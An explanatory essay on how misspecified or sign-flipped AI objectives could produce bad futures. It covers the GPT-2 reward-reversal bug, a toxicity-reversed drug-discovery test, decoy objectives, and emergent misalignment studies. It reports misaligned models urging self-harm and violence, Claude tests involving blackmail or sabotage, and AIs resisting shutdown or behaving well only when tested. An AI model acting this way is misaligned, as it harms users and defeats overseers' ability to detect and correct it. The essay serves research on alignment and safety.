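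Alexander and Hutter address a related problem in measuring an AI agent's intelligence by the rewards it collects across many environments. They argue that an agent that collects large punishments should have negative intelligence. The choice of reference computer determines how much each environment counts, and they propose allowing only reference computers that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. The symmetry is therefore the theorist's choice and doesn't follow from considering all possible goals.

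In practice, developers want products that help people, so their systems' objectives are much more likely than one in a million to involve what people enjoy and dislike. This makes good outcomes far more likely than if objectives were chosen at random, just as aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. It could also make some terrible outcomes more likely, since a system designed to prevent suffering has a representation of suffering, which a paperclip maximiser lacks.

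### What happens to the things an objective omits

An incomplete objective is a more realistic problem than a random one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective includes only some of the things people value. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so at some point increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it can't fall.

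Their first theorem shows that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The AI would do this even without hostility to what people value, because it can use the resources.

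Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The site's total value is the sum of its scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because those are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with low scores on both and high scores on the other two.

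| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first improvements help because the site was neglecting revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, the objective's score keeps rising while total value falls. A designer who stopped the experiment early would think the incomplete objective was working well.

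The total value is still positive at the end. Diversity and well-being don't fall below 0, because in this example a score of −5 uses as many resources as a score of 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum.

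A dairy with two attributes shows how much depends on that minimum. Let *m* be the amount of milk and *w* the total welfare of the cows, where *w* = 0 means there are no cows. The dairy has enough resources for *m* + *w* = 10, and the total value is *m* + 2*w*. It starts with *m* = 4 and *w* = 6, for a total value of 16. An AI with the objective of maximising milk then takes over. Each unit of welfare it trades for a unit of milk reduces the total value by 1.

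| Lowest possible welfare | Final amount of milk | Final total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −5 | 15 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | 0 |
| −20 | 30 | −10 |

In the first row, the AI might have replaced the cows with tanks of microbes that make milk. Whatever was good about the cows' lives is gone, but nothing suffers. In the other rows, the cows remain, but their lives are worse than nothing. In the last row, their suffering outweighs the value of all the extra milk. The AI has the same objective in every row, so whether it only removes value or also creates disvalue depends entirely on what the minimum is.

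The theorems also depend on the assumption that reducing an attribute always frees resources. In the dairy example, this is often true of comfort, since a crowded barn is cheaper than a spacious one. But making cows suffer doesn't always free resources, because a cow in pain still has to be fed. An AI that can make milk without cows saves the most by having none. An AI will tend to push welfare below 0 only if it needs the animals alive and good treatment costs more than it adds to production.

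How complete an objective has to be also depends on how long and how hard the AI pursues it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that incomplete objectives can still be beneficial if the AI leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. They can also be beneficial if people revise the objective at regular intervals, provided the AI wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI given even a little information about its designer's preferences can improve on the present if its capabilities are limited enough. Revising the objective or limiting the AI's capabilities would not help if the AI could prevent people from doing so.

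### Suffering as a by-product

Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks* that an AI indifferent to human survival could bring about something worse than extinction. Even if such an AI had no use for cows, it might still need workers.

An AI could cause suffering through the tools it builds. Pain is useful to animals because it makes them protect an injury and avoid whatever caused it. A superintelligence might give something similar to the robots or computer programs that work for it, if this were the most efficient way to control their behaviour. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger program that might suffer. An AI might also simulate people or animals in detail to predict their behaviour, and a sufficiently accurate simulation of a creature in agony might itself be in agony.

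An AI could cause this suffering even if its goal didn't mention suffering. The goal would have to be large enough to require a great many workers or simulations and give no weight to how they feel, as is the case with maximising paperclips.

*Suffering-focused AI safety*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the harm would then be astronomical even if only a small portion of the AI's resources went to purposes that involve suffering. If an AI ran 10²⁰ worker programs and one in a million suffered, 100 trillion minds would be suffering, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. An AI that had already killed everyone would probably leave little happiness to offset this suffering.

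### Whether efficient tools would suffer

One objection is that good tools don't need to suffer. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature and a chess program avoids bad moves, and few people think either is in pain. Yudkowsky's third mind, which makes real discoveries without any conscious experience, would be an extreme example, although he says he isn't certain such a mind is possible.

Pain is also a poor way to control behaviour. It often continues long after an animal has learned what it can from an injury, and it can prevent the animal from doing anything else. Evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, while an engineer could use a damage signal that doesn't feel unpleasant. An AI trying to save energy would remove its workers' suffering if that suffering used energy and contributed nothing.

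This is a good reason to doubt that the most efficient workers would suffer as much as animals do, but a weaker reason to expect that they wouldn't suffer at all. Perhaps any system that learns flexibly from its mistakes has to feel something when it makes one, so removing the feeling would also remove the ability to learn that way. And if a painful design and a painless one worked equally well, an indifferent AI would have no reason to choose the painless one. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say how often such cases would arise.

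By-products could also be good. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people with almost any goal will acquire knowledge, build complex systems and satisfy some preferences, and that some of these things may be valuable in themselves. It also suggests that digital servants might have bad lives, but that their makers could design them to enjoy their work. An indifferent AI's workers might be happy or might suffer, depending on which feelings happened to be useful. So we can't tell from indifference alone whether the by-products would be good or bad overall.

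An AI that used suffering only as a tool would probably create much less of it than one that valued suffering for its own sake. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books only because he finds it useful to be well-read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she never reads. Likewise, an AI that valued suffering would devote every spare resource to creating it, while one that used it as a tool would create only as much as its work required.

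### Which terrible outcomes need a precise goal

| Outcome | What the AI's objective has to specify |
|---|---|
| Near-best future | Nearly everything that matters, in about the right proportions |
| Lifeless world | Nothing about minds, only a goal that uses resources people need |
| Suffering as a by-product | Nothing about minds, but the goal must require work that involves suffering |
| Universe devoted to suffering | What suffering is, and that more of it is better |

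A goal needs the least precision to produce a future with almost no value. It needs considerably more to produce a universe devoted to suffering, because a goal aimed at suffering can fail in the same way as one aimed at happiness. For example, an AI that maximised the outward signs of pain might fill the universe with recordings of screams. Nobody would feel anything, so the result would be as worthless as a universe full of paperclips. A goal that produces vast suffering might still need fewer details than one that produces a good future, since repeating the same agony forever doesn't make it less terrible.

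Suffering as a by-product lies between these extremes. It doesn't need a precise goal, but it depends on facts about minds and tools that the AI's designers may not know. It would also probably be much smaller than the suffering an AI would produce if it aimed to. If a universe devoted to suffering is worth −100, and an indifferent AI devotes a millionth of its resources to equally painful work, that work is worth −0.0001.

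The smaller disaster could still matter as much if it is far more likely. If the chance of a universe devoted to suffering is one in ten million, its expected value is −100 × 0.0000001 = −0.00001. If the chance of the painful by-products is one in ten, their expected value is the same, −0.0001 × 0.1 = −0.00001. Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, so the need for a precise goal does not by itself show which disaster deserves more concern.

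## Sign errors and near misses in an AI system's objective

An arbitrary goal would probably lead to a future worth about nothing, but a mistake in an objective that captures most of what people like and dislike might lead to a future worse than an empty world. The simplest such mistake is a sign error, which makes a system minimise what its makers wanted it to maximise. OpenAI accidentally made this error in 2019.

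### How GPT-2 learned to write what people liked least

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe the accident near the end of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The paper is about training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to suit people's tastes. In one task, the model had to continue a book excerpt cheerfully. Paid labellers saw four possible continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each continuation a score, *r*, for how much the labellers would like it.

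Training GPT-2 on a score alone would have gone wrong, because a program that scores text makes mistakes about text unlike anything it has seen. When the researchers tried this with an automatic score for cheerfulness, they got strings of words such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". They therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from natural text:

R = *r* − β × log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training would write the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write it, and β scales the penalty for diverging from the original. If the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, log(π/ρ) is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.46.

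While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. OpenAI has not published the faulty code, but a 2024 video script about the incident plausibly suggests that the program used one inverted quantity twice, first in the penalty and then in the total.

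The intended objective is *r* − *P*, where *r* is the reward and *P* is the penalty for straying from natural text. Reversing the sign of the total gives −*r* + *P*, so the model scores higher the further it strays, and it learns to write gibberish. If the penalty's sign was already reversed inside the total, the result is −(*r* + *P*), or −*r* − *P*. The penalty then works as intended because its sign has changed twice, but the reward stays reversed because its sign has changed only once.

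Suppose the reward is 3 for a cheerful continuation, −3 for an obscene one and 0 for gibberish, and the penalty is 1 for readable text and 10 for gibberish.

| Objective | Cheerful | Obscene | Gibberish | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended: *r* − *P* | 2 | −4 | −10 | Cheerful text |
| Total reversed: −*r* + *P* | −2 | 4 | 10 | Gibberish |
| Penalty reversed: *r* + *P* | 4 | −2 | 10 | Gibberish |
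| Both reversed: −*r* − *P* | −4 | 2 | −10 | Obscene text |

A single flip that reversed only the labellers' scores could have had the same effect as the double flip. For example, someone might have mistakenly told the labellers to pick the worst continuation instead of the best.

Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. So when the reward was reversed, GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt.

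The researchers slept through the run and found the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests letting any labeller halt a training run that has gone wrong, an idea borrowed from Toyota, whose factories have a cord for stopping the production line. If labellers were already seeing the output that night, their low ratings would have made the problem worse by giving the reward model more examples of what they hated.

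OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output", but it was maximally bad only on the labellers' scale, and reversing an objective can only steer a system toward whatever that objective rated worst. The labellers were judging a sentence or so of fiction, and obscene text was about the worst thing they expected to see.

### Reversing a search for medicines

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, later reversed part of an objective on purpose. The company's software proposes new molecules that might work as drugs. It normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. After the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference asked how someone might misuse such software, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead.

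Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces part of the 2022 article in which Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two others described the test. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic. The program ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, and Urbina said the work was no different from the company's usual search for drugs.

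As with GPT-2, the result depended on which signs changed. The team reversed the toxicity score but kept rewarding biological activity, so the program still looked for molecules with a strong effect on the body. They also steered the search towards a known type of weapon, which took some expertise.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that a new design would be harder to use than the older weapons, because methods for making those already exist. The test is good evidence that someone can easily redirect a search, but weak evidence about how much harm would follow. It also doesn't show that poisons are easier to find than medicines, since the program did most of the same work in both searches.

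### What a catastrophic flip would require

In both cases, most of the effort went into teaching a program to tell good results from bad ones. Such a program ranks results from best to worst, so people who build one to find the best results have also built much of what they would need to find the worst.

Sign errors also happen without AI. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email that asked for a new password. When a colleague asked about it, Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, called the message "legitimate" and advised getting Podesta to choose a new password at once. Delavan had meant to type "illegitimate", and the mistake helped hackers get into the account. Tomasik, who recounts the story on the website Reducing Suffering, notes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

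A sign error can also prevent harm. If a torturer built an AI to maximise suffering and got the sign wrong, the AI would try to minimise it. Sign errors are more of a threat to good outcomes than to bad ones mainly because far more people are trying to build helpful systems.

A sign flip can produce a future worse than a lifeless world only if the objective accurately captures what makes life worse than nothing. Otherwise the reversed system will aim at something else.

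| What the objective favours | What a reversed AI would aim for |
|---|---|
| More paperclips | No paperclips |
| More happiness | No happiness, as in a lifeless world |
| More happiness and less suffering | As much suffering as possible, and no happiness |
| Less suffering | As much suffering as possible |

Tomasik observes that if the sign might flip, the safest of these moral views would be that only happiness matters. An AI with that objective could still produce a lot of happiness if all went well, but its worst outcome doesn't require any suffering.

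To be dangerous, a sign flip must also change what the AI pursues without damaging its ability to learn and plan. For example, some AI systems get a small extra reward for trying new strategies, which keeps them from getting stuck doing the same thing. If a bug turned this reward into a penalty, the system would probably stop improving.

Finally, the error would cause a catastrophe only if the AI became capable of preventing its own shutdown before anyone noticed what it was doing. GPT-2 could only write text, so a night's delay in noticing the error did no lasting damage.

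### Staying away from the worst outcomes

Developers can try to prevent sign errors by checking their code. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that they also choose designs that are many changes away from any AI that would cause a fate worse than death. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

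Suppose *V* completely and exactly describes human values. One small change would turn an AI that maximises *V* into one that maximises −*V*. A similarly small change would make a calculator add 17 and 17 to get −34 instead of 34, and people deal with this by trying to prevent the error.

Yudkowsky thinks this may be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably similar to one that would destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction seem to be a much smaller target, so designers can keep further away from them.

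An obvious way to limit the harm from a flipped sign is to add a decoy, *W*, to the original objective, *V*, making it *U* = *V* + *W*. The decoy treats something harmless, such as a slip of paper with a certain code on it, as the worst thing that could exist. Suppose the AI could use a unit of resources to create either suffering that *V* scores at −100 or slips of paper that *W* scores at −200. If the sign of *U* flipped, the AI would get 100 for the suffering and 200 for the paper, so it would spend all its resources on paper.

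Yudkowsky expects this decoy to fail because the AI would have a reason to remove it. A properly working AI would try to prevent any of these slips from existing. Nobody would make them in large numbers unless an AI's objective treated them as terrible, so the AI could best prevent them by leaving *W* out of any successor it built. A better decoy would be a harmless event that sometimes happens anyway, since deleting *W* wouldn't stop it. Designers would have to weight the event so that the AI spent only a little effort preventing it.

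Even a lasting decoy would be useless if the error reversed *V* but not *W*. The AI would then maximise −*V* + *W*, creating as much suffering as possible while avoiding the paper.

Forum users credit the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a neater idea. Let *U* run from 0 for the worst world to 1 for the best, and let *X* be a switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises *X* × *U* will create the best world and set the switch to 1. If the sign of this objective flips, the AI will still create the best world but set the switch to −1. This would not protect against an error inside *U*, such as counting pain as pleasure.

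Yudkowsky's preferred remedy for early systems is to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's objective. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any effects that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a full description of human values. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If a sign error then reversed the objective, the AI might seek bad outcomes, but its objective wouldn't rank torture above death.

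A reader of the Arbital entry points out a serious drawback of this remedy. If the AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would be indifferent between them. It would also not let a severely ill patient die, even if the patient begged to die.

Another reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because values are comparative. To learn how much someone values freedom from pain, for example, an AI has to compare it with being in pain. Yudkowsky's principle implies that early systems shouldn't try to learn human values in general, so developers who follow it could lose some of the benefits of an AI that understands those values.

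### How likely a catastrophic sign error is

The GPT-2 bug started an argument on LessWrong about whether a catastrophic sign error was more likely than people had thought. One participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on the reverse of the intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In their experience, systems with this bug usually just failed to learn. They had not calculated the figure, and they avoided going lower mainly out of caution about very small probabilities.

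Another participant lowered their probability estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000 after hearing this argument. Others were less reassured because the error had already happened once at a leading company.

The one-in-a-million estimate doesn't apply well to GPT-2, which could already write when the reversed training began and so could produce fluent obscenity instead of failing to learn. The participant who gave the estimate thought the bug was more plausible if people inserted a goal into an AI that was already very capable, but doubted that they would build AI that way. Developers now routinely fine-tune models that have already learned a great deal, which is somewhere between these two cases.

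The estimate is also for everyone dying, which is a loss of value. Active disvalue should be less likely, because the reversed objective would also have to be accurate about suffering to produce it.

Much of the argument was about whether people would notice the error in time. Optimists pointed out that a reversed system would behave strangely from early in its training, long before it learned to deceive anyone. Pessimists replied that tests, monitoring and careful developers all fail sometimes. Computing time is also expensive, which gives companies a strong incentive to keep training runs going while their staff sleep.

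Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, and small changes in these assumptions can produce very different estimates. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10 chance of making a sign error, 1 in 10 such errors leaves the rest of the system working, and 1 in 10 of those affects an objective that is accurate about suffering. If people miss 1 in 1,000 of these remaining errors, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. If they miss 1 in 10, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

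Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI designed to reduce suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign error that reversed its goal would make it create as much suffering as possible. If the chance of such an error is more than one in a million, giving the AI this goal would increase expected suffering.

The same calculation is much less worrying for someone who mainly wants more happiness. If the future would contain little happiness by default, an AI that minimised happiness would have little to remove.

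Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no firm view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. The result depends heavily on how much suffering the future is assumed to contain by default. If that is a thousandth of the possible suffering, the sign flip would have to be more likely than 1 in 1,000 to outweigh the benefit.

### Almost right and worse than entirely wrong

An objective can also be almost right without a reversed sign. Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. The suffering would be much less concentrated than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't optimizing for suffering. But an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create these minds.

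People sometimes cause similar problems for animals. Some Buddhist organisations buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters wait nearby to trap the birds again. If nobody cared about animals, this trade would not exist. Tomasik nevertheless presumes that human concern for animals today prevents more suffering than it causes.

*The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a 2012 forum post about "friendly AI" (FAI), argues that nearly friendly AIs could be more dangerous than AIs that nobody tried to make friendly. In one example, an AI loves humanity but decides to euthanize everyone, like a sick old dog, with a virus that causes intense happiness until death. In another, an AI cuts people's brains in half to satisfy the slightly different desires of each side. The first outcome would be an enormous loss of value but would not make the world's total value negative. The second might, if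 the people survived and suffered.

The near-miss argument can be drawn as a graph of the future's value against how closely an AI's objective matches human values. The value is about 0 when the objective has nothing to do with people and +100 when the match is exact. If near misses are bad enough, the curve dips below zero before rising, because a partly accurate objective leads the AI to create minds without being accurate enough to give them good lives.

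Tomasik draws a related curve showing how the risk of a near miss changes with the amount of research on aligning AI with human values. The risk is about zero with no research, because nobody's AI gets close to alignment, and zero with perfect research, because the AI is fully aligned. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower the risk, depending on whether current research is before or past the peak.

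A commenter on the 2012 post objects that people aren't intelligent or reliable enough to get so close, and are far more likely to build an AI that simply kills everyone. If so, few projects would reach the dip, but it could still exist.

Tomasik himself raises a better reason to doubt the dip. An AI with nearly human values might still avoid the worst kinds of pain, while one whose only goal is to make paperclips might cause them as a by-product. So the left end of the curve could already be below zero, with the near misses above it. He also suggests that a near-miss AI might misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and so create far fewer conscious minds and less suffering.

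The average outcome also depends on how many near misses are terrible. Suppose most lead to a mediocre future worth +20 and the rest to one worth −100. The average falls below zero only if more than one in six is terrible, since 5/6 × 20 − 1/6 × 100 = 0. If the mediocre futures are worth only +1, about one in a hundred is enough. So even if a few near misses would be horrifying, an objective close to human values could still be better on average than one that ignores those values.

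### When an AI learns its goals

Much of this discussion is about an AI that follows a formula for what people value. Language models don't contain such a formula. What they have learned about human values is spread across a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, which training adjusts together, so a cosmic ray that changed one of them would be very unlikely to reverse the model's goals.

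A sign error is more plausible during training, when a few lines of code can determine which behaviour every adjustment strengthens. The GPT-2 bug was such an error. After training, reversing the reward no longer changes the model, so developers know when to look for the problem. Someone reading GPT-2's output that night would have noticed the bug quickly. A sign error would be harder to detect in a model that could recognise a test and behave well during it.

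Yudkowsky's remedy is difficult to apply to models that learn from the internet, because their training data describes torture as well as kindness. Giving every bad outcome the same label may not be enough either, because a system can learn what people consider worst even if nobody ranks the bad options. GPT-2's labellers picked the best of four continuations without ranking the other three, yet the reward model learned to score explicit text very low. Labellers would sometimes have picked a gloomy continuation when the others were worse, but they had instructions never to pick an explicit one.

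Near misses are common in systems that learn their goals, because feedback only approximates what people want. Training can also spread unwanted behaviour far beyond the examples used. In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it harmful more generally.

The GPT-2 experiments also included a much milder near miss, in which a slightly wrong objective produced a dull but fairly truthful summariser. Ziegler and colleagues trained the model to summarise news articles, and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the articles, and 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied. By the researchers' own check, 29 of 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2.

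One harmless case can't show that near misses will stay harmless as AI systems gain power. But an error like the one Tomasik describes could fill the universe with misery only if the AI could create vast numbers of minds and people couldn't correct it.

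## How much training turns a model harmful, and how much restores it

Researchers can compare how easy it is to make a language model harmful or beneficial by fine-tuning copies of it on bad or good examples and counting how many examples it takes to change each copy. Most of these experiments are about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated settings.

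### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for a flaw, and the answers didn't mention one. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity.

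*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One copy of the model learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither copy became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code caused the change only when it was slipped to users who didn't want it.

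The rate of bad answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even after training on 6,000 bad examples, the model answered most questions normally.

### Turning the model back

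Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They report that wrong advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

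They then trained the copy that had become misaligned after training on insecure code on good examples instead. Thirty-five steps (adjustments of the model's parameters) on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

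A later experiment suggests some caution about such small numbers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The experiment used a different model and different data, so it doesn't refute the OpenAI figure, but the OpenAI test is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

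### The two directions side by side

| Training | Model | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples | Bad answers to 6% or 20% of questions |
| Insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Five open models | About 1,000 to 4,600 examples, in 8 to 36 steps | Last check before misalignment appeared |
| Secure code (Wang and colleagues) | Turned GPT-4o | About 120 examples, in 35 steps | Bad answers down to 0.1% |
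| Correct health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Turned GPT-4o | 35 steps | Bad answers down to 0.5% |

Turning a model harmful may take fewer than the 6,000 examples used, because that was just the size of the dataset. Comparing 6,000 with the 120 examples that restored the model gives a ratio of 50, which may therefore overstate how much easier restoring is. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models repeatedly during training to see when misalignment began. Dividing the number of examples the models had seen by then by 120 gives a ratio of between about 9 and 38.

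The difference disappears when training is counted in steps, because Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step and the OpenAI team used four. Neither steps nor examples are a good measure of effort. A step based on more examples adjusts the model more reliably, and the size of each adjustment depends on settings that varied between the studies. The figures don't support the idea that turning a model harmful takes much less training than restoring it, but they don't establish a ratio either.

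The comparison would also be unfair even with better counting. OpenAI had already put a great deal of effort into making GPT-4o helpful, and the 120 examples only had to bring that helpfulness back. GPT-4o had even written the good answers, so the restored model was learning to write what it would have written before the harmful training. Restoring it with so few examples therefore doesn't show that making a model helpful in the first place takes little training.

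The bad examples also relied on earlier training. GPT-4o had learned what a Ponzi scheme is during pre-training, its original training on an enormous body of text. Nothing in the 6,000 pieces of code explains it.

The researchers also used different standards of success for the two directions. They counted a model as turned harmful when it gave bad answers to a minority of questions, but as restored only when it gave hardly any. Nobody has reported how many examples it would take to make GPT-4o malicious as reliably as it is normally helpful.

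### Narrow good training also spreads

A fairer test starts with a model that has had no safety training. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a small model that would try to help with almost any request. They trained it on 500 examples of good responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts, and 500 ordinary helpful answers. The model then did significantly better on a general safety test, including on kinds of request that they had filtered out of its training.

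OpenAI found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that shared 95% of their training. For the other 5%, one model was trained on health conversations and rewarded for beneficial behaviour. It did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and significantly worse on one.

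A related model, trained on beneficial behaviour in many fields, was also harder to make harmful. After the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that other kinds of reinforcement learning might give similar protection.

The number of good examples can matter much less than what they contain. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work to achieve a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting such temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The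 team got its best results from conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test.

Training on 120 examples was enough to restore behaviour that GPT-4o had recently lost, while training on 10,000 did little to correct a weakness that Claude's original safety training had left.

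### Why bad behaviour spreads instead of staying narrow

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned in other areas too, though it could in principle learn only to give bad medical advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues have studied why this broader effect, called emergent misalignment, occurs, and have produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises their later work, in which they argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

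One reason is that the narrow lesson is to give bad advice about medicine while still giving good advice about everything else, but the training examples contain only the bad medical advice. A model that becomes worse in general will fit them just as well, and nothing in the data corrects it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but found no clear case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

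The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. Being honest only about health is a more complicated lesson than being honest in general, which may be why training on OpenAI's health conversations improved so much of the model's other behaviour. The advantage of broad lessons over narrow ones therefore doesn't favour harm over benefit.

Some models hardly change. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each moved towards the worst possible score. For example, a model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would score 0.5, because it moved 40 of the 80 points available. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079.

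The last two models are also the newest, but that doesn't prove newer models are safer. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may not have reached the parts of it that matter. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since the model also got worse at ordinary tasks.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible overall. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could have missed an effect that appears mainly in very large models.

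### Choosing between characters

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning selects among the many characters, good and bad, that a model already represents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each new training example is then evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes flawed code for a class that asked for it is being helpful. This explains why Betley and colleagues' second control behaved so differently.

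Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the behaviour of copies that training had made misaligned.

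In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Weakening such features brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

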